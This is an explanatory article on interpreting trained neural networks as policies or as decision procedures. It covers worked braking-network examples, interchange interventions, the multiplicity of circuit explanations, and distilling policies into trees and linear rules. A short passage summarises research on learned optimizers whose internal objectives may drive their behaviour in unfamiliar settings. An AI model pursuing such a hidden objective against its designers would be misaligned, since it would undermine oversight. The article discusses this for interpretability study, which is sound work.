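# Interpreting trained neural networks as policies or decision procedures

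## What is a policy, and how can a trained network be one?

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for anything the system might have observed. Chess programs, robot controllers and chatbots all have policies. In many of them, the policy now comes from a neural network, a large arithmetic formula whose numerical settings are set by training. Because no one wrote the rule down, anyone who wants to know what the network will do has to study the trained network. They can treat it as a policy and ask which actions go with which observations, or treat it as a decision procedure, a series of steps that ends in an action, and ask what the steps are. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

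### States, actions and rewards

A policy is usually defined within a Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a loop between an agent (the learner and decision-maker) and an environment (everything outside the agent). At each step, the agent receives the current state s and selects an action a. One step later, it receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This restricts what counts as a state, because a state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

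One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to its base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy for this robot is a table with two rows, such as "search when high, recharge when low". The robot has two options in one state and three in the other, so there are six such tables, not counting policies that choose between actions at random.

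What makes one table better than another is the return, the total reward over a run. Later rewards often count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy with a high expected return.

Sutton and Barto define a policy as a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state, while a stochastic policy can spread the probability over several. The reward is not part of the policy, and Sutton and Barto place its computation outside the agent. Two robots with the same table of action probabilities therefore have the same policy, even if engineers trained one to collect cans and the other to do something else.

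### When the observation is not the whole state

Few real systems receive the full state. Suppose a car's only sensor measures the distance to an obstacle ahead. When the reading is 4, the car may be closing fast and need to brake, or closing slowly and be able to coast. A rule that uses only the current reading must treat both cases the same way. A rule that also uses the previous reading can distinguish them, because the gap shrank by 3 in one step if the previous reading was 7, but only by 2 if it was 6.

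For this reason, the general definition makes a policy a function of the history. In *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Roy (2024) writes the history of all actions and observations so far as h = (A₀, O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ), and defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action after each history. His first example is a dialogue whose actions and observations are text messages, and language models fit the definition in roughly this way. The simpler form π(a | s) applies when the state summarises the history without losing anything relevant.

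Histories grow without limit, so practical systems work from summaries of them. A system can keep the last few observations and actions, or a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the environment's hidden states that the system updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. It can also use a recurrent network, whose loops carry information forward from earlier steps. According to Sutton and Barto, a summary is lossless if any two histories that share it also give the same probabilities for the next observation, for every possible next action.

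Their short-corridor example illustrates how much a poor summary can lower the return. The corridor has three positions with a goal at the right-hand end, and every step gives a reward of −1. In the middle position the two actions are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. All three positions look the same to the agent, so a deterministic policy without memory must always choose "right" or always choose "left". Starting from the leftmost position, it never reaches the goal. A stochastic policy that picks "right" with probability p does eventually reach it, with an expected return of −(4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). That is about −44 at p = 0.95, and the best value, about −11.6, comes near p = 0.59. But a policy that can depend on its own past moves doesn't need randomness. It can choose right, left, right and reach the goal in three steps, for a return of −3.

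Defining a policy over histories also covers systems that keep learning while in use. Such a system's rule for the current situation changes from day to day, but Van Roy points out that its function from whole histories to action probabilities stays the same, because the history already contains everything the system has learned from.

### From weights to actions

The can-collecting robot needs two rows in its table. A table for camera images would need a row for every possible image, so engineers instead use a formula with adjustable numbers, such as a neural network.

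A network consists of units arranged in layers. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results (often with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training changes the policy by adjusting the weights.

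The following network is small enough to run by hand. Its output determines whether a car brakes or coasts. Its inputs are the car's speed v and the distance d to an obstacle ahead, both nonnegative.

- h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)
- h₂ = max(0, v − d)
- score = h₁ − h₂

The network brakes if the score exceeds 1 and otherwise coasts. Its weights were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned through training. At v = 3 and d = 4, the first hidden unit has activation 2. The second unit's sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The score is 2 and the car brakes. At v = 2 and d = 4, both hidden units are at 0, so the score is 0 and the car coasts. The second hidden unit is active only when the obstacle is very close relative to the car's speed. At v = 3 and d = 1, for example, the activations are 5 and 2, the score is 3, and the car brakes.

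Without the ReLU, the score would be (2v − d) − (v − d), which is just v. The distance would cancel out, and the car would brake at any speed above 1, even on an empty road. A network of any size whose units are all linear is equivalent to one with no hidden layers. With a nonlinear function in the units, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, a result that Sutton and Barto credit to Cybenko (1989). Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

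The threshold makes this policy deterministic. To get a stochastic one, designers usually give each action a score of its own and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a | h) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the score of action a given the history, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1000 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

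If coasting has a fixed score of 1 and braking keeps the score that the network computes, the probability of braking at v = 3 and d = 4 is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. At v = 2 and d = 4 it is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The two actions are equally likely when the braking score is 1, which was the old threshold. Always taking the more probable action, and coasting in a tie, therefore gives the deterministic version.

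The braking score of 2 is an action preference, which affects only how often braking is selected. Sutton and Barto warn that such preferences have no interpretation in terms of reward, so the score is not a forecast of how good braking would be. Other networks do estimate the expected return of each action, and a rule then selects the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds of network output one number per action, so you can't tell from the numbers alone which kind produced them.

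### Three descriptions of one network

We can now describe the braking network in three ways. The first description lists its six weights, its layout and the threshold. Anyone who has this list can work out the other two descriptions, but for a network with billions of weights it would be nearly unreadable. The second is the decision procedure, which computes two differences, sets any negative one to zero, subtracts one from the other, and compares the result with 1. The third is the policy, which is the function from (v, d) to "brake" or "coast", regardless of how it is computed.

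Different weights can give the same policy. For example, doubling both weights into the first hidden unit and halving the weight out of it doubles the unit's activation but leaves its contribution to the score, and therefore every action, unchanged. Different procedures can also give the same policy. Van Roy notes that an agent may be complex software, but it affects the environment only through its policy, so any other implementation that generates actions with the same probabilities produces the same distribution of histories. An observer who sees only the actions and observations therefore cannot tell the implementations apart, however long the record.

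A policy covers histories that never come up, so it is more than a record of behaviour. Van Roy distinguishes an optimal policy, which must do as well as possible from the starting state, from a uniformly optimal one, which must do as well as possible from every state, including those it has no chance of reaching. Two cars could drive identically for years and still have different policies, if they would act differently in a situation that neither has met.

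The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in his book *Vision* (1982) that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and the representations they work on, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. A policy resembles the computational level, a decision procedure the algorithmic level, and the weights the implementation level, but the first and last of these match only loosely. Marr wanted the computational level to explain why the computation suits the task, whereas a policy is just a function and includes no reasons. Weights are not physical, since the same weights can run on different chips. Multiplying them out layer by layer is also already an algorithm of a kind, though it is too fine-grained to explain much. Researchers have to examine a trained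 network to find out whether it also has a coarser procedure that a person could follow.

### Classifiers, and the software around the network

A network that only labels images fits the definition too, as the one-step case. The image is the observation and the label is the action, and the label has no influence on which image comes next. Sutton and Barto call the corresponding learning problem a contextual bandit: the learner picks an action to suit the situation, and the action affects only the immediate reward. (Classifiers usually learn from correct labels and not from rewards, but the finished map from input to output has the same form.)

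Whether a task counts as one-step is partly the modeller's decision. In a project that Sutton and Barto recount, Theocharous and colleagues (2015) trained two policies to choose which offer a bank's website should show each visitor. One was trained to get an immediate click, as if each visit were unrelated to the others, and the other to get clicks over a visitor's repeated visits. On logged data, the short-term policy did better on clicks per visit, and the long-term policy did better on clicks per visitor.

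In all these cases the policy depends on the whole path from observation to action, and the network is usually only part of that path. The braking network follows one policy with a threshold and a different one with a softmax, even though its weights are the same. Designers also often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before they apply the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the braking probability of 0.73 rises to 0.88, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.62. Reddy and colleagues (2016), whose simulated glider Sutton and Barto describe, lowered the temperature from 2.0 to 0.2 while the glider learned to climb on rising air. They had rescaled the value estimates to run from 0 to 1, so the change in temperature alone took the best-rated action from about 1.6 times as likely as the worst-rated one to about 148 times as likely.

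Ordinary code can alter a policy just as much. Suppose the car's software applies the brakes whenever the distance is below 1, whatever the network outputs. At v = 1 and d = 0.5, the hidden activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 1, and the network outputs "coast", but the car brakes. Or suppose the car has only the distance sensor, and a few lines of code compute the speed from two successive readings. Those lines are part of the policy and make it a policy over histories, even though the network has no memory.

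Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, but they allow that the boundary between the two can be drawn differently for different purposes. They ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go. Each answer describes the same driving with a different set of actions, and therefore a different policy.

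## What does an algorithm tell us that a policy does not?

The braking network gets its score by subtracting one hidden unit's activation from another's, but that is only one way to get it. When speed and distance are both nonnegative, the score always equals

max(0, min(v, 2v − d))

If the distance d is no greater than the speed v, the score is (2v − d) − (v − d) = v, which is the smaller of v and 2v − d. If d is between v and 2v, only the first unit is active, so the score is 2v − d, which is now the smaller of the two. If d is greater than 2v, both units output zero, and the formula also gives zero because 2v − d is negative.

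A second car could therefore run a program that takes the smaller of two danger estimates, v and 2v − d. A third could skip the score and brake whenever v is above 1 and d is below 2v − 1. All three cars have the same policy, so they would behave identically in any road test.

Someone who can change values inside the cars can do better. At v = 3 and d = 1, the first car's hidden activations are 5 and 2, and it brakes. Suppose an experimenter replaces the 5 with 2, the same unit's activation at v = 3 and d = 4. The score drops to 2 − 2 = 0 and the car coasts. The matching change in the second car replaces the estimate 2v − d with its value at v = 3 and d = 4, which is also 2. This car uses the smaller of 3 and 2, which is 2, so it still brakes. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and many studies of networks' internal procedures rely on it.

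### What each description is good for

Every system that turns observations into actions has a policy. The policy is precisely defined, and anyone can test it from outside by supplying an input and recording the action. An engineer can combine it with a model of the environment, such as equations for how braking changes a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, to work out whether the car ever hits the obstacle.

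After a thousand test drives, an engineer knows only what the car did in response to a thousand observations, and has to guess what it would do in response to others. A procedure gives the engineer a reason to expect a particular action for those too. If the car brakes only when the smaller of v and 2v − d exceeds 1, the engineer can tell without any slow-speed tests that it will never brake at a speed of 1 or below, however close the obstacle is.

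Knowing the procedure also helps an engineer change the policy, because two cars with the same policy can need different edits. Suppose the engineer wants the car to start braking further from obstacles, by replacing 2v − d with 3v − d, without changing its behaviour at low speeds. In the program that takes the smaller of two estimates, this takes one change. In the network, changing the first unit's weight from 2 to 3 can also make the car brake at low speeds. At v = 0.8 and d = 0.5, for example, the score rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and the car now brakes. To prevent this, the engineer must also change the second unit from max(0, v − d) to max(0, 2v − d).

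Some claims about a system are only about its procedure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, the paper's example of a non-optimizer, keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. The paper concludes that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour.

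"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the objective that its own search uses. Only an optimizer has the second kind, but any object has the first, because one can always define an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to anything else.

By this definition, a chess program that searches is an optimizer, but a giant table of the same moves is not. Nobody could build the full table, so strong play in many new positions is some evidence of a more compact procedure. But we can't tell from the moves alone whether that procedure is a search. Researchers have looked inside networks that play Sokoban and chess and found signs of planning. Sometimes they have also found a solution inside the network that it did not play.

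Knowing which algorithm a network runs matters for predicting its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer in unfamiliar surroundings to keep working towards its own objective, because it computes its actions from that objective. They treat this as an assumption, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for behaviour with a coherent aim.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

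If someone programmed a car, we can easily say which procedure it follows, but for a trained network we first have to define what following a procedure means. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) discusses possible definitions using a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double the sum. According to the standard, parts-based account, it follows the first algorithm only if some part of it corresponds to 2x, and the second only if some part corresponds to x + 1.

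Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop a precise version of this account. In one of their examples, a person or network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the second two, and then compares the two answers. A network implements this algorithm if each intermediate answer corresponds to something in the network, and changing that thing has the same effect on the network's output as changing the answer would have on the algorithm's.

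In a small network that they wrote by hand, two hidden units have equal activations exactly when the first two objects match. The correspondence is harder to see in networks trained on the task. Earlier work by Geiger and others found no set of units in a trained network that carried the intermediate answers. Rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer did reveal the answers. This means reading the layer along new axes that each mix several units.

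Morrison thinks the search for parts of a network that match the steps of an algorithm has produced too little. By his account, it has explained a handful of circuits on a handful of tasks, perhaps because most networks have no such parts. Looking only at inputs and outputs, even for new inputs, can't distinguish a network that computes 2x + 2 from one that computes 2(x + 1), because the two give the same result for every number. He proposes defining a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other mappings.

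A network that implements 2x + 2 needs one adjustment to learn 4x + 2, because only the multiplier changes, and two to learn 4x + 4. A network that implements 2(x + 1) needs one adjustment to learn 4x + 4, which is 4(x + 1), and two to learn 4x + 2, which is 4(x + ½). A network that has memorised four outputs has to change each one separately, so its earlier training doesn't help it learn either mapping. The two braking procedures differ in the same way, since the engineer's repair took one change in one and two in the other.

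Morrison tried this on two small networks with the same layout but different random starting weights. He trained both on 2x + 2 and then retrained them on six other mappings. The first network learned mappings such as 4x + 4 faster, and the second learned mappings such as 4x + 2 faster. He concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2. He is right to say "might", because learning speed can be evidence against one candidate without confirming the other.

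A later conference poster, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025), applied the method to image networks that sorted ellipses into two classes. Some of these networks appeared to detect area and circularity separately, and others jointly. Several standard comparisons of weights and activations did not reveal this difference, just as they had not for the networks that did arithmetic.

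Morrison acknowledges that, under this definition, the algorithm a network implements depends partly on its learning rule and training data. Two copies with identical weights carry out the same arithmetic on every input, yet they could count as implementing different algorithms if their designers would retrain them by different methods. He argues that this is less objectionable than it sounds. But it is a serious problem for anyone asking which steps led to a particular action, because the steps are the same in both copies. Learning speed seems more useful as evidence of how a network will respond to further training than as a definition of what it is doing now.

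### How many explanations pass the tests

The parts-based account also has a problem, because whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which correspondences between the two one allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching task that compares the first two objects, works out the final answer directly from all four, and then passes that answer on. It never compares the second two objects as a separate step. It still implements the three-comparison algorithm under a sufficiently elaborate correspondence, because the result of the missing comparison can be worked out from the two values the circuit computes.

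This is an instance of a general result that Sutter and others proved in 2025. As Geiger and colleagues explain it, if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Roughly, the algorithm must be able to fit inside the network, and the network must lose little information from layer to layer. Sutter and others proved that the required correspondences exist but found them very hard to learn in practice.

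More than one explanation can fit a network even if we rule out elaborate correspondences. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two common research strategies on this network.

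The first strategy looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that does the task alone, and then interprets what each unit in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. The second strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where the match was perfect, including at least one for each algorithm.

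Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, but not to one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

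These counts treat the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two incompatible explanations. That difference matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but less to someone who only wants to know the steps. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that the experimenters added, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. And a circuit that works alone may not be the one the full network uses. Still, thousands of conflicting explanations passed the field's own tests.

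Some methods return explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language network, with random weights. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from a network's activations, could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive. A probe's success on a trained network is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned, unless the probe does clearly worse on a random network.

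Nobody can list all the explanations of a real language model, but researchers can test how much the result depends on the analyst. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices that analysts make when they look for a circuit, such as how to disable components and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of roughly where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. These statements were meant to model what a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

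Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, lower than for random circuits but still substantial.

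Some of these circuits were not good explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer on only about half of the examples, compared with about 95% for the largest. Part of the disagreement is therefore between explanations that a careful analyst would reject. The statements were also about location and size, not the steps of an algorithm, and the study covers one model and one task. It does show that a published circuit may depend a good deal on the settings used to find it, even if each setting is defensible.

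*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks work in the same way, without identifying what that way is. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if they do half the time.

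They tested it on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high against one another. The four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting procedures. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

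Such a test could let researchers study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. It still has the problem of multiple circuits, though, because researchers must identify the irrelevant components before they can alter them. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to do this, and Mahale's results suggest that other analysts might have identified different components as irrelevant.

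### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Someone who believes that each network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Researchers call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the standards applied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a precondition for any claim to have found the true explanation. Most current studies do not meet this condition. Passing the usual tests therefore does not show that an algorithm is the one the network uses, since a different algorithm may pass them too.

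Méloux and colleagues point out that science sometimes accepts more than one explanation of the same thing. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and all indicate correctly how to change it, a practical person may not care which is true. The two braking procedures do not both meet the second condition. They produce the same actions but imply different results when somebody edits the network, and an engineer who trusts the wrong one will get a car that brakes when it should not.

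Some evidence suggests that knowing a procedure helps with prediction even when nobody has shown that the procedure is unique. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a language model's answers would be right. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier researchers had found that a model solves this task by checking each bound and combining the results, and they had located the intermediate values in the model's activations.

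Their stronger method takes those values from a new question, inserts them into the model's runs on other questions, and checks whether the answers in those runs change to match. If they do, the model is probably using its usual procedure, and its answer to the new question is probably right. On familiar questions, this worked about as well as the model's confidence in its answer, or slightly better. On unfamiliar questions, such as those with prices in lira instead of dollars, it did better than the alternatives, including confidence and probes chosen without regard to the procedure. Its average score across the tests for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

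Confidence is part of the policy, because it comes from the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. The method's improvement over confidence therefore comes from information that was not in the policy's probabilities for those questions. However, the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be.

Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition of implementation, under which a network may implement many algorithms at once, but they say that few of those algorithms explain much. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network does with untried inputs and how it changes with further training. An elaborate correspondence between algorithm and network, fitted to known cases, gives no reason to expect either prediction to succeed. A correspondence that uses the network's own ways of representing things is more likely to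 predict well, which is part of the case for simple correspondences such as rotations.

Algorithmic explanations therefore need to meet stricter standards, but non-uniqueness does not rule them out. Simplicity alone is too weak a standard, since many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found were equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who have allowed too many kinds of explanation restrict the kinds in advance and state the restriction. If many explanations fit because several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour, it recommends interventions that separate the pathways. When several explanations still remain, it recommends reporting all of them. An engineer can then rely on any prediction they share, and needs further tests only where their predictions differ, as those of the two braking procedures do about the effect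 of changing a 2 to a 3.

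## In what simpler forms can a learned policy be written?

The braking network's policy fits in two lines:

- If v is greater than d, brake when v is greater than 1, and otherwise coast.
- If v is not greater than d, brake when 2v − d is greater than 1, and otherwise coast.

These lines form a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. This tree has three tests and four end points, called leaves. It follows the cases already worked out for the score, so it matches the network at every speed and distance.

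Few networks convert neatly into a simpler form, so engineers usually have to settle for a surrogate policy, which is a tree, linear formula, short program or finite-state machine fitted to imitate the network. A surrogate's size matters, as do its fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network, and the return it earns when it acts alone.

### Exact trees and their size

The same conversion works for any network of ReLU units that ends in a threshold or picks the highest score. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Once we know which units are on, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a tree can test the units one by one and then compare the resulting sums. In the braking tree, testing whether v exceeds d is the same as testing whether the second hidden unit is on. The tree doesn't need to test the first hidden unit, because 2v − d can't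 exceed 1 when that unit is off.

A tree built this way isn't always the smallest. An equivalent tree that brakes whenever v is above 1 and d is below 2v − 1 has only three leaves.

The number of possible cases grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so 64 units give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Many of these may never occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on along a straight line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. The limit rises to 679,121 with four inputs, and with 64 or more inputs every combination is possible. Further layers divide the regions again.

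The tests also get longer. For a policy that reads an image of 80 by 80 pixels, each test is a weighted sum of up to 6,400 numbers. An exact tree for such a network would be no easier to read than the network's weights.

Most tree-fitting programs use short tests that compare one input at a time with a fixed number, such as "is the speed above 2?" On a plot of speed against distance, these tests produce only vertical and horizontal boundaries. At speeds above 1, the braking network's boundary is the slanted line d = 2v − 1, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase.

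For speeds from 1 to 3 and distances from 0 to 5, a tree can divide the speeds into k equal strips and give each strip its own braking distance. If it uses the network's braking distance at the middle of each strip, the tree and the network disagree on 20/k percent of this area. Each strip needs two leaves, so reducing the disagreement to 5% takes 8 leaves, 1% takes 40, and 0.1% takes 400.

Oblique trees can test weighted sums of inputs, so they need only one test for this line, but their tests are harder to read. An engineer who suspects that 2v − d matters can also add it to an ordinary tree as an extra input.

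### Fitting a tree to a network

An engineer fitting a tree has to choose which states to fit it to. In behaviour cloning, the engineer records what the network does while it is in control and fits the tree to that record. But the tree makes mistakes the network doesn't, and these lead to states that aren't in the record. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car is soon closer to the obstacle than it ever was under the network's control, and the record has no examples of what to do there.

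Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that collects examples from the tree's own runs. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state it reaches, together with its action.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, picking states more often if a mistake there could be costly.
3. Fit a tree to the sample.
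4. Run the new tree and record the states that it reaches. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the record.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in testing.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return the network can expect from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the network afterwards, and the minimum is over all actions a. If a car near an obstacle can expect a return of 9 from braking and −100 from coasting, and the network brakes, the weight is 109. On an empty road, where coasting is worth 10 and braking 9, and the network coasts, the weight is 1. Each recorded visit to the dangerous state is therefore used 109 times as often in fitting the tree as each recorded visit to the empty road.

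This method needs an estimate of Q, which many networks don't provide. For a network that outputs only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities instead. This substitution is justified for networks trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards randomness in the choice of actions. For other networks the resulting weights are less accurate, since a strong preference for an action may not mean that the alternatives are much worse.

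VIPER builds on an older method, DAgger, which also collects states from the surrogate's runs but weights them equally. Bastani and colleagues proved that with a weighted version of DAgger, the surrogate's return is at most about Tε below the network's, where T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the weighted training error. The corresponding bound for DAgger has an extra factor, the largest loss of return that one wrong action can cause. This factor can grow in proportion to T if one mistake forfeits all later reward. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

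One example shows why high fidelity can be the wrong target. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A side exit near the left end gives a reward of T, and the right end gives a reward between T − 1 and T. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy in every state but one, yet misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

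The trees that VIPER produced ranged from tiny to very large:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Nodes include tests and leaves, so the cart-pole tree has a single test. The returns on the first three tasks are the highest possible. On Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. Having a network to imitate also helped. An earlier method that trained a cart-pole tree without one reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 runs.

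In the Atari Pong result, the network takes the screen image as input, but the tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity. Another program has to extract those numbers from the image, and its errors would affect the policy's actions. The tree has 769 nodes, which is small enough for a computer to check, but few people would want to read it.

### Linear policies and programs

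A linear policy gives each action a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and takes the action with the highest score. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With x for the car's position and u for its velocity, the scores are:

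- push left: 0.969x − 30.830u + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592u − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237u + 0.054

A reader can work out from nine numbers how the car behaves near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5. Pushing left scores highest when the velocity is below about −0.009, and pushing right scores highest at almost every velocity above that. So the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, except when it is almost still, and gains height with each swing.

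VIPER has to compute the network's action in every new state that the surrogate reaches, which is impossible with only a fixed set of recorded runs. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits a linear policy to such a record. The method pushes the surrogate's action probabilities towards those of the original policy (the "expert"). It also favours actions with a high advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the gain in expected return from taking action a instead of following the expert.

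One test of the advantage term used a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which apply almost the same force. A surrogate that picks a different action with the same force loses fidelity but not return. In this task, adding the advantage term gave higher and steadier returns than copying alone. In a version of Mountain Car, where small errors matter less, copying alone was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues derive the method from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much. It subtracts a penalty, which is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities multiplied by γ/(2(1 − γ)³). At a discount rate of 0.99, this factor is 495,000, while the bound assumes that returns never exceed 100. Unless the two policies are within about a hundredth of each other in every state, the bound allows the surrogate to lose its entire return.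 In practice, the algorithm replaces the factor with an adjustable setting.

The main application is a trading policy that buys or short-sells a financial asset. The linear surrogate reduced to one rule: buy if the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and sell short if it is smaller. The rule is profitable only if trades cost nothing, as the experiment assumed. The expert was a large collection of decision trees, not a neural network, and most of its inputs had substantial importance, even though the surrogate's rule uses only order volumes.

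### Measuring how easy a policy is to follow

Whether a tree of 31 nodes is simpler than a linear policy with 31 weights depends on what the reader wants to do with the policy. Counting parameters can mislead, because a person working out one action from a tree needs only the tests along one path. User studies could help settle which form is simpler for a given use, but they are expensive.

Kohler and colleagues estimated the effort of following a policy without using human subjects. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrote each policy in plain Python with every operation spelled out, which they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements regardless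 of how many parameters they had.

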